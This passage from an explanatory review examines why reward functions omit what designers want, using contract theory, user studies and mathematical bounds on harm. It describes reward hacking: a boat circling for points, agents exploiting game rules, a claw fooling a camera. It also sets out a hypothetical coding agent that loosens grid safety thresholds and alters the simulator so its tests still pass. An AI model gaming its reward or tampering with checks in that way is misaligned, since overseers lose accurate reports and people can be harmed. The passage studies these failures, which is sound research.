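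*Relational Contract* (Reynolds, 1989), a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, describes an earlier analysis of engine contracts. The analysis measured how firmly each contract fixed the price at the outset, using 44 data points from 13 contracts with two manufacturers. Prices were looser when the work lay further in the future and when the technology was less certain, but firmer when the manufacturer had a worse record of disputes. Reynolds explains the effect of reputation by comparing two house builders who do equally good work. It is safer to leave details for later with a builder who adjusts the price fairly when the customer changes their mind about the carpets than with one who charges heavily for every change.

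These results fit the theory, but they come from only two manufacturers, and some other difference between them could explain the apparent effect of reputation.

Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, offers stronger evidence about drafting costs, from 150,000 contracts written by 85 procurement offices over 11 years. When officers retire, their colleagues suddenly have more contracts to write, which makes careful drafting harder for reasons that have little to do with how complicated the purchases are. Warren found that higher workloads led to less competitive bidding and fewer fixed-price contracts.

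*Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012), an earlier report on the same research, found that busier officers' contracts were also more likely to be renegotiated and that the government spent more. The same was true of 4.6 million defence contracts, except that busier defence officers used more fixed-price contracts, the opposite of what the paper's model predicts. Renegotiation is only indirect evidence of missing terms, since the parties may change a contract for other reasons.

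Lighter workloads may improve results too. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) found that an additional officer raised the probability that a research contract would produce patents by 2.5 percentage points, with the same budget and number of purchases. Better drafting could explain this, but so could closer supervision of the work.

People also add detail for reasons that have little to do with the work. In *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz (2016) used software to compare the text of contracts open to public scrutiny in regulated industries with that of private contracts. The public contracts were longer and contained more rigid clauses, especially where political competition was stronger and elections were closer. Moszoro and his co-authors think officials were protecting themselves against opponents who might challenge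 a deal. A developer worried about bad publicity might likewise add rigid criteria to a reward, making it longer but no closer to the intended reward.

### One author and no counterparty

In the contract for peas, the farmer has a reason to ask about hurricanes and the buyer has a reason to ask about rotten peas. Each looks for gaps that would lose them money. A draft reward has no second party to check it this way, and the owner of the vase may not know that a reward exists. A designer working alone may therefore overlook things that a negotiation would have brought up. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party to a contract may keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal valuable information, a reason that doesn't apply to a designer working alone.

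Stanczak and colleagues try to find a second party by describing a language model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract that the user proposes, where rejection means that the model does not converge on the desired output. This stretches the comparison too far. Training can fail because rewards come too rarely or because an engineer chose bad settings, and neither failure is a refusal. A contractor who turns down a job may have a better offer and might change their mind for higher pay, whereas multiplying every reward by ten would not change which policy is best.

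### Paying an agent and forming one

An employer has to give up money to motivate someone, and much of contract theory is about how much to give up. Suppose a discovery is worth $100, and a researcher who works hard enough to succeed with probability e bears a cost of 50e² dollars. If the employer promises a bonus of y dollars for success, the researcher chooses e = y/100. The employer's expected profit is then

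(y/100) × (100 − y),

which is highest when y is $50 and the researcher succeeds half the time. A bonus of $100 would make success certain but leave the employer with nothing. A developer doesn't face this trade-off, because reward points cost nothing to award and the agent has no prior dislike of work to overcome.

Employees also bring habits and values to a job. A robot trained from scratch has only what it learned in training, and language models fall somewhere in between.

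An employer who adds a rule about vases can expect people to follow it the next day, but a developer who adds a penalty to a reward function usually has to retrain the agent before its behaviour changes.

### Courts and loopholes

A court can sometimes fill the gaps in a contract with implied terms, whereas training tends to produce behaviour that exploits the gaps in a reward function.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that companies behave similarly, because anyone who maximises one quantity under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow. They ask whether a company already making the most profit it legally could would make more if a law disappeared. If so, it must have been operating at the limit of that law. Their proof that a best solution lies on the boundary covers only a simple class of problems, and they acknowledge that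 other problems can have solutions well inside the limits.

People who bid for contracts look for gaps too. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, which studies highway paving, finds that bidders respond strategically when they expect the plans to change. Suppose a plan calls for 1,000 tonnes of asphalt and 1,000 cubic metres of digging, but an experienced bidder expects 1,500 cubic metres. A bid of $50 a unit for each totals $100,000 under the plan, and so does a bid of $20 for asphalt and $80 for digging. If the bidder is right about the digging, the first bid will bring in $125,000 and the second $140,000.

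Contractors and trained agents therefore differ partly in degree. A contractor may avoid exploiting a loophole out of shame, or for fear of a lawsuit or of losing future work. An agent has no comparable restraint unless its designer or earlier training supplies one, and it may make millions of attempts during training. Reynolds's reasoning about house builders suggests that a designer should write a reward function as carefully as someone hiring the builder with the bad reputation would write a contract.

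### Do agents and designers have conflicting interests?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that an AI agent, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own and in principle shares its designer's goal. They reply that the agent's goal comes from the specified reward. Where that differs from the intended reward, the agent earns more reward by taking actions that are worse for the designer. They call such systems "weakly strategic", and use "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their rewards or manipulate people.

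This reply is convincing about behaviour. A robot that earns a point per box may break the vase for much the same reason as a careless mover who is paid by the box. But the two conflicts have different causes. A courier who dislikes driving would still dislike it under a perfect contract. The robot's conflict with its designer comes from what the reward leaves out, so a corrected reward would remove the conflict, provided that training on it worked.

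A weakly strategic robot also doesn't bargain, bluff or anticipate what its designer will do next. Results that depend on such behaviour, including Maskin's procedure and the objections to it, don't apply to this kind of robot, but they might apply to a strongly strategic system. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculated that designers might have to "buy out" such a system before it would accept a new reward.

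### Which reasons carry over?

Bounded rationality applies best to reward functions, because it concerns what a person can think of and does not require a second party, a court or a price. It may even explain omissions in rewards better than it explains gaps in contracts. Maskin and Tirole's argument rests on the fact that the parties to a contract can often wait to see what happens and settle the details then. An agent in training, however, receives a numerical reward immediately.

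Drafting cost applies to reward functions almost as well, and the evidence for it in contracts is better. The busy officers in Warren's study had much the same problem as an engineer writing a reward function to a deadline. The main difference is that training can make a rare contingency common.

Of the three reasons, non-implementability carries over least well from contracts to reward functions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only the measurable part of a job still applies, but the obstacles are mostly different. Verification is a problem in contracts because the other side may dispute the facts, whereas a reward designer's problem is the lack of a way to measure them. Rewards that come too rarely have no real counterpart in contracts, because a courier can read about a bonus before setting out, while a learning agent has to earn it by accident before it can learn from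 it.

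## What do studies of people and models writing rewards show?

If omissions are routine, they should be easy to find wherever people write rewards. Researchers have looked for them in published reward functions, in rewards volunteers wrote under observation and, more recently, in rewards language models wrote.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on cars that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping rewards, which are points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. It is often easy to construct a scenario in which a shaping reward discourages good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, suits ordinary traffic, but it makes no exception for a pedestrian beside the car who starts acting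 unpredictably, so the car has a reason to stay where it is.

Knox and colleagues also devised eight checks for reward functions. Most, and often all, of the published rewards failed the first three, which test for unsafe shaping, pairs of journeys that the reward ranks differently from how people rank them, and too much tolerance of risk. A later check tests for missing attributes. A reward for driving could omit many, including journey time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car.

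All eight author teams who described how they designed their rewards used trial and error. They chose a reward, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward. This process corrects faults that appear in the test drives, so it misses faults that arise only in circumstances the tests don't include.

### Four numbers in a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found the same habit outside driving. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people, more than half of them doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for a very small task.

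The agent moves around a grid of 16 squares (36 for the first 12 participants), with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be hungry on as few steps as possible. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward had to work whichever corners held the food and water.

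The simplest correct answer gives one point for every step without hunger. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to avoid thirst than hunger. This led to a different set of numbers:

| State | Simplest correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
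| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, an agent on a lucky trip earns 0.3 a step walking to the food, 1 a step eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and −1 a step walking back. That comes to 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. About 60% of trips are unlucky, because the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. An agent that stays at the water never eats, but it can earn up to 0.3 a step.

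Most participants (83%) judged each state by how good it was in itself. Only 30% mentioned anything like rewards adding up over time, although the learning algorithm maximises the total.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed for at least one placement of the food and water. Eleven of those rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, so these failures are omissions. The other five rewards failed even in the easier placements, so their failures are closer to ordinary mistakes.

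This is good evidence that omissions can be routine even in a simple task, but it comes from one task and doesn't fully explain why they happen. The participants knew that the food and water would move and had only two yes-or-no facts to reward, so they hadn't overlooked a feature. Many evidently failed to work out the consequences of the numbers they chose. But they also had only an hour, and a $10 bonus for the best results, so some may have stopped when their reward function seemed good enough.

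Almost all participants (97%) added shaping rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward. Booth and colleagues also found that trial and error can tie a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier placements, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward scored 138,092 during training, and the submitted one scored 1,031. A carefully tuned reward may therefore stop working when its designer switches algorithms, even if the task and the agent's surroundings stay the same.

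### One environment at a time

A reward usually has to work in many environments, and designers often find that correcting it for one breaks it for another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then treated each reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and inferred a common reward from all of them. If one room contains a vase and another contains people, the designer can decide how much delay to accept to protect the vase without thinking about the people, and then make the same decision for the people without thinking about the vase.

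In tests on grid navigation and a robot arm, this method took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all environments at once. It also reduced regret, the reward an agent loses by behaving less than perfectly, by 69.8% in new environments. The gains were smaller in follow-up experiments, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

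In the grid study, volunteers saw the correct route and moved sliders until the robot followed it, so they only had to work out how to express a goal they had been given. Real designers also have to decide what they want and choose which environments to look at.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) tried to help with that choice. Their program proposes the situation that should reveal most about what the designer wants, and the designer revises the reward if the robot behaves badly there. When 14 robotics experts used it on a simplified driving task, their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than when they worked through random situations or ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the current reward made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

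The experts also saw failures, such as a car narrowly avoiding a collision, that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations.

The program chooses from a set of possible environments that somebody has to supply. He and Dragan acknowledge that if the real world differs drastically from that set, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Scoring a reward before training

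Training an agent is a slow way to find out whether a reward is any good. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a quicker test, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the coefficient compares that ranking with the one the reward function produces. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

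where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. It ranges from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe journey, nothing for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The safe journey, the parked car, the crash and the risky car make six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them as people would. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Driving earns more on average than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The designer may never have noticed this, because each of the three numbers seems reasonable on its own.

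Eleven practitioners chose between two finished rewards for the task with food and water. They picked the better one 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% of the time with it, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the rankings. Six of them spent longer on the choice without the coefficient and still did worse. This suggests that more time isn't always enough, though they may have taken longer because they were stuck.

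Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder problem, choosing weights for the eight terms of a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The difference is large but uncertain, because the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient didn't save much work, since people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

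In all of these experiments, the participants chose numbers for features that the researchers had supplied. Muslimani and colleagues state the assumption that the eight terms are enough to express the goal. We can therefore learn a lot from these experiments about how badly people judge combinations, but very little about how often they fail to think of a feature.

The coefficient can miss a feature too. If none of the examples contains a vase, a reward that ignores vases can still score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that examples from only one part of an environment may hide faults elsewhere, and they recommend choosing examples of very different behaviour.

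### When language models write the reward

A language model can choose the features as well as the numbers. In a typical system, the model reads a task description and some information about the simulation, often its source code, and writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one, keeps the best and asks the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems under the same conditions. The main comparison covered 21 simulated robot tasks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Most systems had five rounds, with eight new rewards in each.

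Each task already had its own reward function, which the researchers call the reference reward and did not show to the model. Most systems used the reference reward, or a similar score, to decide which of the model's rewards to keep. Others had a model watch the robot and judge whether it had completed the task.

Policies that earned a high reward did not always behave well. Two people rated 257 clips for whether the robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally. On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also hand-wrote programs that made the robot hop along facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned a comparable reward.

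In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That force is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and would be enough to cause severe pain.

The omissions come partly from the reference rewards. The one for walking combines an upright posture, forward speed and low effort, which leaves out much of what people mean by walking. A system that keeps whichever reward leads to the highest reference score is likely to repeat that omission, however well the language model writes rewards. Task descriptions also usually specify what the robot should achieve but include little about how it should do it.

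Only two raters took part, and both were authors of the paper. They agreed closely about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less about whether it had moved naturally (0.54). The result on HumanoidBench was still fairly clear, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The problem was less common across all tasks. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 were rated very low for naturalness.

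Having someone watch the robot doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the caregiving tasks, the raters scored completion higher than the benchmark did, often because they could not see whether the tool was touching its target. The judging model's scores differed most from the benchmark's on the highest-scoring policies, which are the most important to tell apart. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant part of the scene, and the researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips.

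### Stress-testing a written specification

Chatbot developers often begin with a model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave and helps shape the rewards used in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where these documents give too little guidance. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who has to address a company's board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

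This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000. Twelve models from four companies responded to them. Another model rated each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000.

These counts do not measure how often ordinary users run into a gap, because the researchers wrote the requests to be difficult. Models from different companies learned from different guidelines, so it is unsurprising that they disagree. The five OpenAI models in the study make a more informative comparison because the company trained them to follow the same published specification. Three models judged by majority vote whether each response complied with it. All five responses failed to comply in 9.7% of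 the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

If five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, so that no response could satisfy them all. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found contradictions, as well as principles that could be interpreted in several ways.

Another of their results is closer to an omission. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges passed all five responses 17.9% of the time. The specification seems to allow very different responses in these cases. The test can't show whether its writers overlooked the conflict, thought it too rare to address, or deliberately left the choice to the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that in training, the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's responses have to decide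 wherever the principles conflict or leave a gap.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Five models may agree because the specification is clear or because they learned the same habit from similar data. If they all handle an unforeseen case badly in the same way, the test will not flag it. The scenarios also combine values from an existing list, so the method can find conflicts nobody considered but is much less likely to find a value missing from the list.

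The judges often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the figure rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The link between disagreement and faults in the specification looks real, but the number of faults found depends heavily on who is reading it.

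### The boat race and other surprises

Researchers also discover omissions while working on something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, including 16 new ones from the researchers involved. The cases were selected for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common omissions are. It probably also overrepresents unforeseen omissions, because designers who knowingly leave something out have less reason to be surprised.

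The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but they can also score points by hitting targets along the way. The agent, which was trained on the game's score, found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

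The score would have worked better on a course where the targets didn't reappear or weren't so close together in a lagoon, because circling would have earned much less. Since this kind of omission depends on the layout of the course, designers can't find it by reading the reward function alone.

Here are five of the cases, with the reason that seems to fit each one best:

| Case | What earned reward | What the agent did | Likely reason for the gap |
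|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | The game's score | Circled in a lagoon | Unforeseen, perhaps also saved effort |
| StarCraft II | Damage to enemies' health or shields | Let shields recover, then damaged them again | Unforeseen |
| Pokémon Red | Screens unlike earlier ones | Watched moving water and flowers | Unforeseen |
| NetHack | The game's score | Killed monsters on the early levels | The real goal was too rare to learn from |
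| Robot claw | A person's judgement of a video | Put the claw between the camera and the object | Hard to measure, or unforeseen |

In StarCraft II, the shields of one species recover over time. The designers probably knew this ordinary rule of the game but didn't connect it with the reward. The Pokémon agent stayed in the starting town because the animated scenery there kept producing new images. Its designer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. The fix took little effort and needed only known methods, so the designer most likely hadn't thought of the problem beforehand.

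NetHack is the clearest example of a reward that cannot be implemented. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that would learn nothing. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters. The rarity of success explains why researchers needed a substitute, but they may still have failed to foresee what agents would do when rewarded for score.

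The claw is harder to classify. People judged from a video whether the robot was holding an object, and the agent learned to make the robot look as though it was. This is a measurement problem, because a single camera angle shows depth poorly. But the researchers solved it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they could presumably have done from the start if they had expected the trick.

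None of these five accounts describes anyone deciding that a circumstance wasn't worth covering. The boat race comes closest. Using the game's own score was standard practice for such games, and it saved the work of writing a separate reward for each one. The researchers later wrote that they had "assumed" the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, which sounds like an oversight. But they might have made the same choice even if they had foreseen a small chance of failure, since the boat was only part of a test and a bad result would do little harm.

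An unforeseen gap can also stay hidden until a more capable agent finds it. In another NetHack task, the agent had to travel several levels down and stand next to a character called the Oracle. One agent had a 40% success rate, far higher than earlier agents, but it never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. When a monster happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had used the same reward function without exposing this fault.

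We can't tell whether designers failed to foresee a gap in a reward or accepted it unless we know what they considered before training, and they seldom publish this. Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers who had published driving papers to learn the details of their rewards. OpenAI's explanation of its flattering chatbot is unusually helpful because it covers what staff had discussed before the release.

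## How much harm can an omission do, and how much detail would prevent it?

The boat that circled in a lagoon did no damage outside its game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published examples of reward hacking are similarly harmless, and that designers can usually correct the reward afterwards. They doubt that this will remain true of much more capable agents. Researchers can't tell from past failures whether it will, so they have tried to work out mathematically when an omission becomes harmful and how much a designer would have to specify to prevent the harm.

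### Rewarding one thing out of two

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The specified reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The agent keeps changing the world until the specified reward is as high as it can go.

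Suppose two attributes, x and y, share 10 units of a resource. The designer's value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. An even split gives 3.22, the highest value possible. An agent that earns reward only for x will keep moving units from y to x. If y can't fall below 0.01, x ends at 9.99 and the designer's value is −2.30. If y can fall to a millionth, the value is −11.51.

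Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little more and earn more reward. This holds however much people care about the attribute.

The damage may not show at first. If both attributes start at 2, with 6 units unused, the designer's value is 1.39. The agent first uses the spare units to raise x to 8, which increases the value to 2.77. Then it starts taking units from y. When y reaches 0.42, the value is back to 1.39, and any further reduction leaves the designer worse off than without the agent.

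A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every value u, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u must be compact, meaning it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or very bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, full optimisation takes the designer's value below any given level. The example with x and y meets this condition when both are measured on a logarithmic scale.

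### Losses with a limit

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem doesn't show that the designer ends up worse off, because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall very far. If y can't go below 1, the agent stops at x = 9 and the designer's value is 2.20. That is 1.02 less than an even split would give, but 0.81 more than the starting value of 1.39. A reward that gets the balance right is therefore worth producing if doing so lowers the designer's value by no more than 1.02. Otherwise, the designer should use the agent with the incomplete reward, which is still better than not using the agent.

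Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes every value function with a lower limit, although omissions can do harm there too. Neth's simpler alternative requires that some omitted attribute be above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum be worse than the present. Full optimisation must then leave things worse than they are now. With a floor of 1, this condition holds if x and y both start at 4, which is worth 2.77, but not if they start at 2. So an omission is more dangerous when things are already going well, because there is more to lose.

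In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own examples, the omission does limited harm. A service that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The service's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only the first two. Optimisation brings these to 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1, while an even split would give 20. If the service had started with 2 for each rewarded attribute and 6 for each of the others, its value would have fallen from 16 to 14.1, about 12%.

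Adding the missing attribute to the reward does not always help. In the first example, with a floor of 0.01, different rewards lead to these results:

| Specified reward | Final x | Final y | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 ln x + 0.001 ln y | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| x alone | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

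A rough weight of 20% for y prevents most of the loss if the reward has the right shape. The fourth reward weights x and y nearly equally but does no better than leaving y out, because moving a unit from y to x always gains 0.02 points. A designer can list everything that matters and still overlook that people want some of each.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for rewards that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade those attributes off wrongly. Such a reward can lead to a terrible result if and only if people would hate some state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers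 who are not satisfied at all. The theorem shows that harmful rewards of this kind exist when the condition holds, but not that designers are likely to write them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A broken vase is a loss, but nobody would call it a catastrophe. In the paper on catastrophic performance that they published later in 2026, Marklund and colleagues measure how bad a result is by comparing it with two others. The baseline value B is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is what the designer can expect from a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

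V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

They illustrate the orthogonal value with the building game Minecraft. Players have spent years building a city in a grid of a billion cells, and then every cell is filled at random with one of 440 kinds of block. This destroys the houses and parks, but the result is still better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The formal definition replaces "at random" with the simplest distribution that a program can describe without any information about what the designer wants.

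If an office is worth a million points as it stands and nothing once its contents are scrambled, a robot that breaks a 500-point vase causes a catastrophe of degree 0.0005. Destroying half the value would be a catastrophe of degree 0.5. Because V is an average, a 1% chance of scrambling the whole office has the same degree, 0.01, as the certain loss of 1% of its value. A designer who is especially worried about a small chance of losing everything would also need another measure.

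In the March paper, Marklund and colleagues describe how an omission might lead to a large loss. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because even writing a change that the operators accept takes skill.

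### Counting the bits

The same paper contains a theorem about how much information a reward needs in order to be safe. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r* and r̂ | The intended and the specified reward, which give each outcome a number |
| I(r*; r̂) | The information that the specified reward carries about the intended one, in bits |
| T | The safety threshold, which is the average intended reward that the agent must achieve |
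| q | A reference value: the average intended reward a very capable agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what people want, plus half the standard deviation |
| a | Attainability: the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for the most attainable outcome |

Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that maximises r̂ can reach the threshold only if

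I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D(T, q),

where D(T, q) = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)). This second factor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The threshold has to lie between q and the best result that somebody could achieve with no knowledge of either the environment or the designer's preferences.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case. Every outcome is either safe, with an intended reward of 1, or unsafe, with an intended reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, but the agent will find out and then pick the outcome in that group with the highest specified reward. The specified reward therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in each group.

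If one outcome in a thousand is safe (q = 0.001), it takes about 10 bits to point to a safe one. With a threshold of T = 0.5, the reward needs to be right in only half of the groups, which reduces the average to about 5 bits per group. Any half will do, which saves one more bit per group and brings the exact figure to 3.98 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the reward must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

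Half a megabyte is roughly the size of a novel stored as plain text, so a designer could supply it. Other values give very different answers:

| Reference value q | Attainability a | Least information needed (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a thousand | One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
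| One in a thousand | One in a trillion | 500 gigabytes |

The bound grows in proportion to 1/a, but making q a thousand times smaller only about doubles it. The bound is prohibitive only if particular outcomes are extremely hard to attain, or if safe outcomes are so rare that specifying one takes millions of bits.

Marklund and colleagues think that both are true of a coding agent. In their example, an outcome is the complete future history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the length of a history overstates the detail needed, because only some of it has to be right. Describing every cell of the Minecraft grid takes 1.1 gigabytes. If a good city requires only a million particular blocks and the rest can be anything, specifying a good city takes 1.1 megabytes, however large the grid is. In the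 simplified case, with a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is then about 550 gigabytes. With a thousand particular blocks, it would be 0.55 gigabytes.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem requires the intended rewards of different outcomes to be independent. Learning that people dislike a broken vase on Monday would then give no information about a broken vase on Tuesday. Real preferences have far more structure. In the earlier example with thirty yes-or-no features, thirty numbers determined the reward in all 1.07 billion situations, as long as each feature had the same effect everywhere. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 960 bits in total.

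A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same intended reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that a is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If they always are, a cell of a million outcomes is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

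If a cell held a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least one was attainable would be 63%, and the bound would fall from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. "All boxes delivered and nothing broken" covers many histories, and when one route is blocked another is often open. But all the histories in which a patient recovers may depend on whether a cure exists.

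The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this in their later paper. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted human needs to what the Earth provides, such as oxygen. Good outcomes may therefore be easier to attain than independence would suggest, although a very capable agent could also reach many bad ones.

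The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, so the designer can't simply reward the agent for doing nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who scores actions directly, for instance by training an agent to imitate people. But Marklund and colleagues point out that such an agent can't discover things nobody knows how to do, whereas a designer who rewards outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it.

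The theorem applies to an agent that exactly maximises a reward fixed in advance. A designer who can correct the reward during use may need to specify less at the start. Many current systems also stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximise a reward afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave to future research whether such systems may still act as though they did.

### What pretraining already supplies

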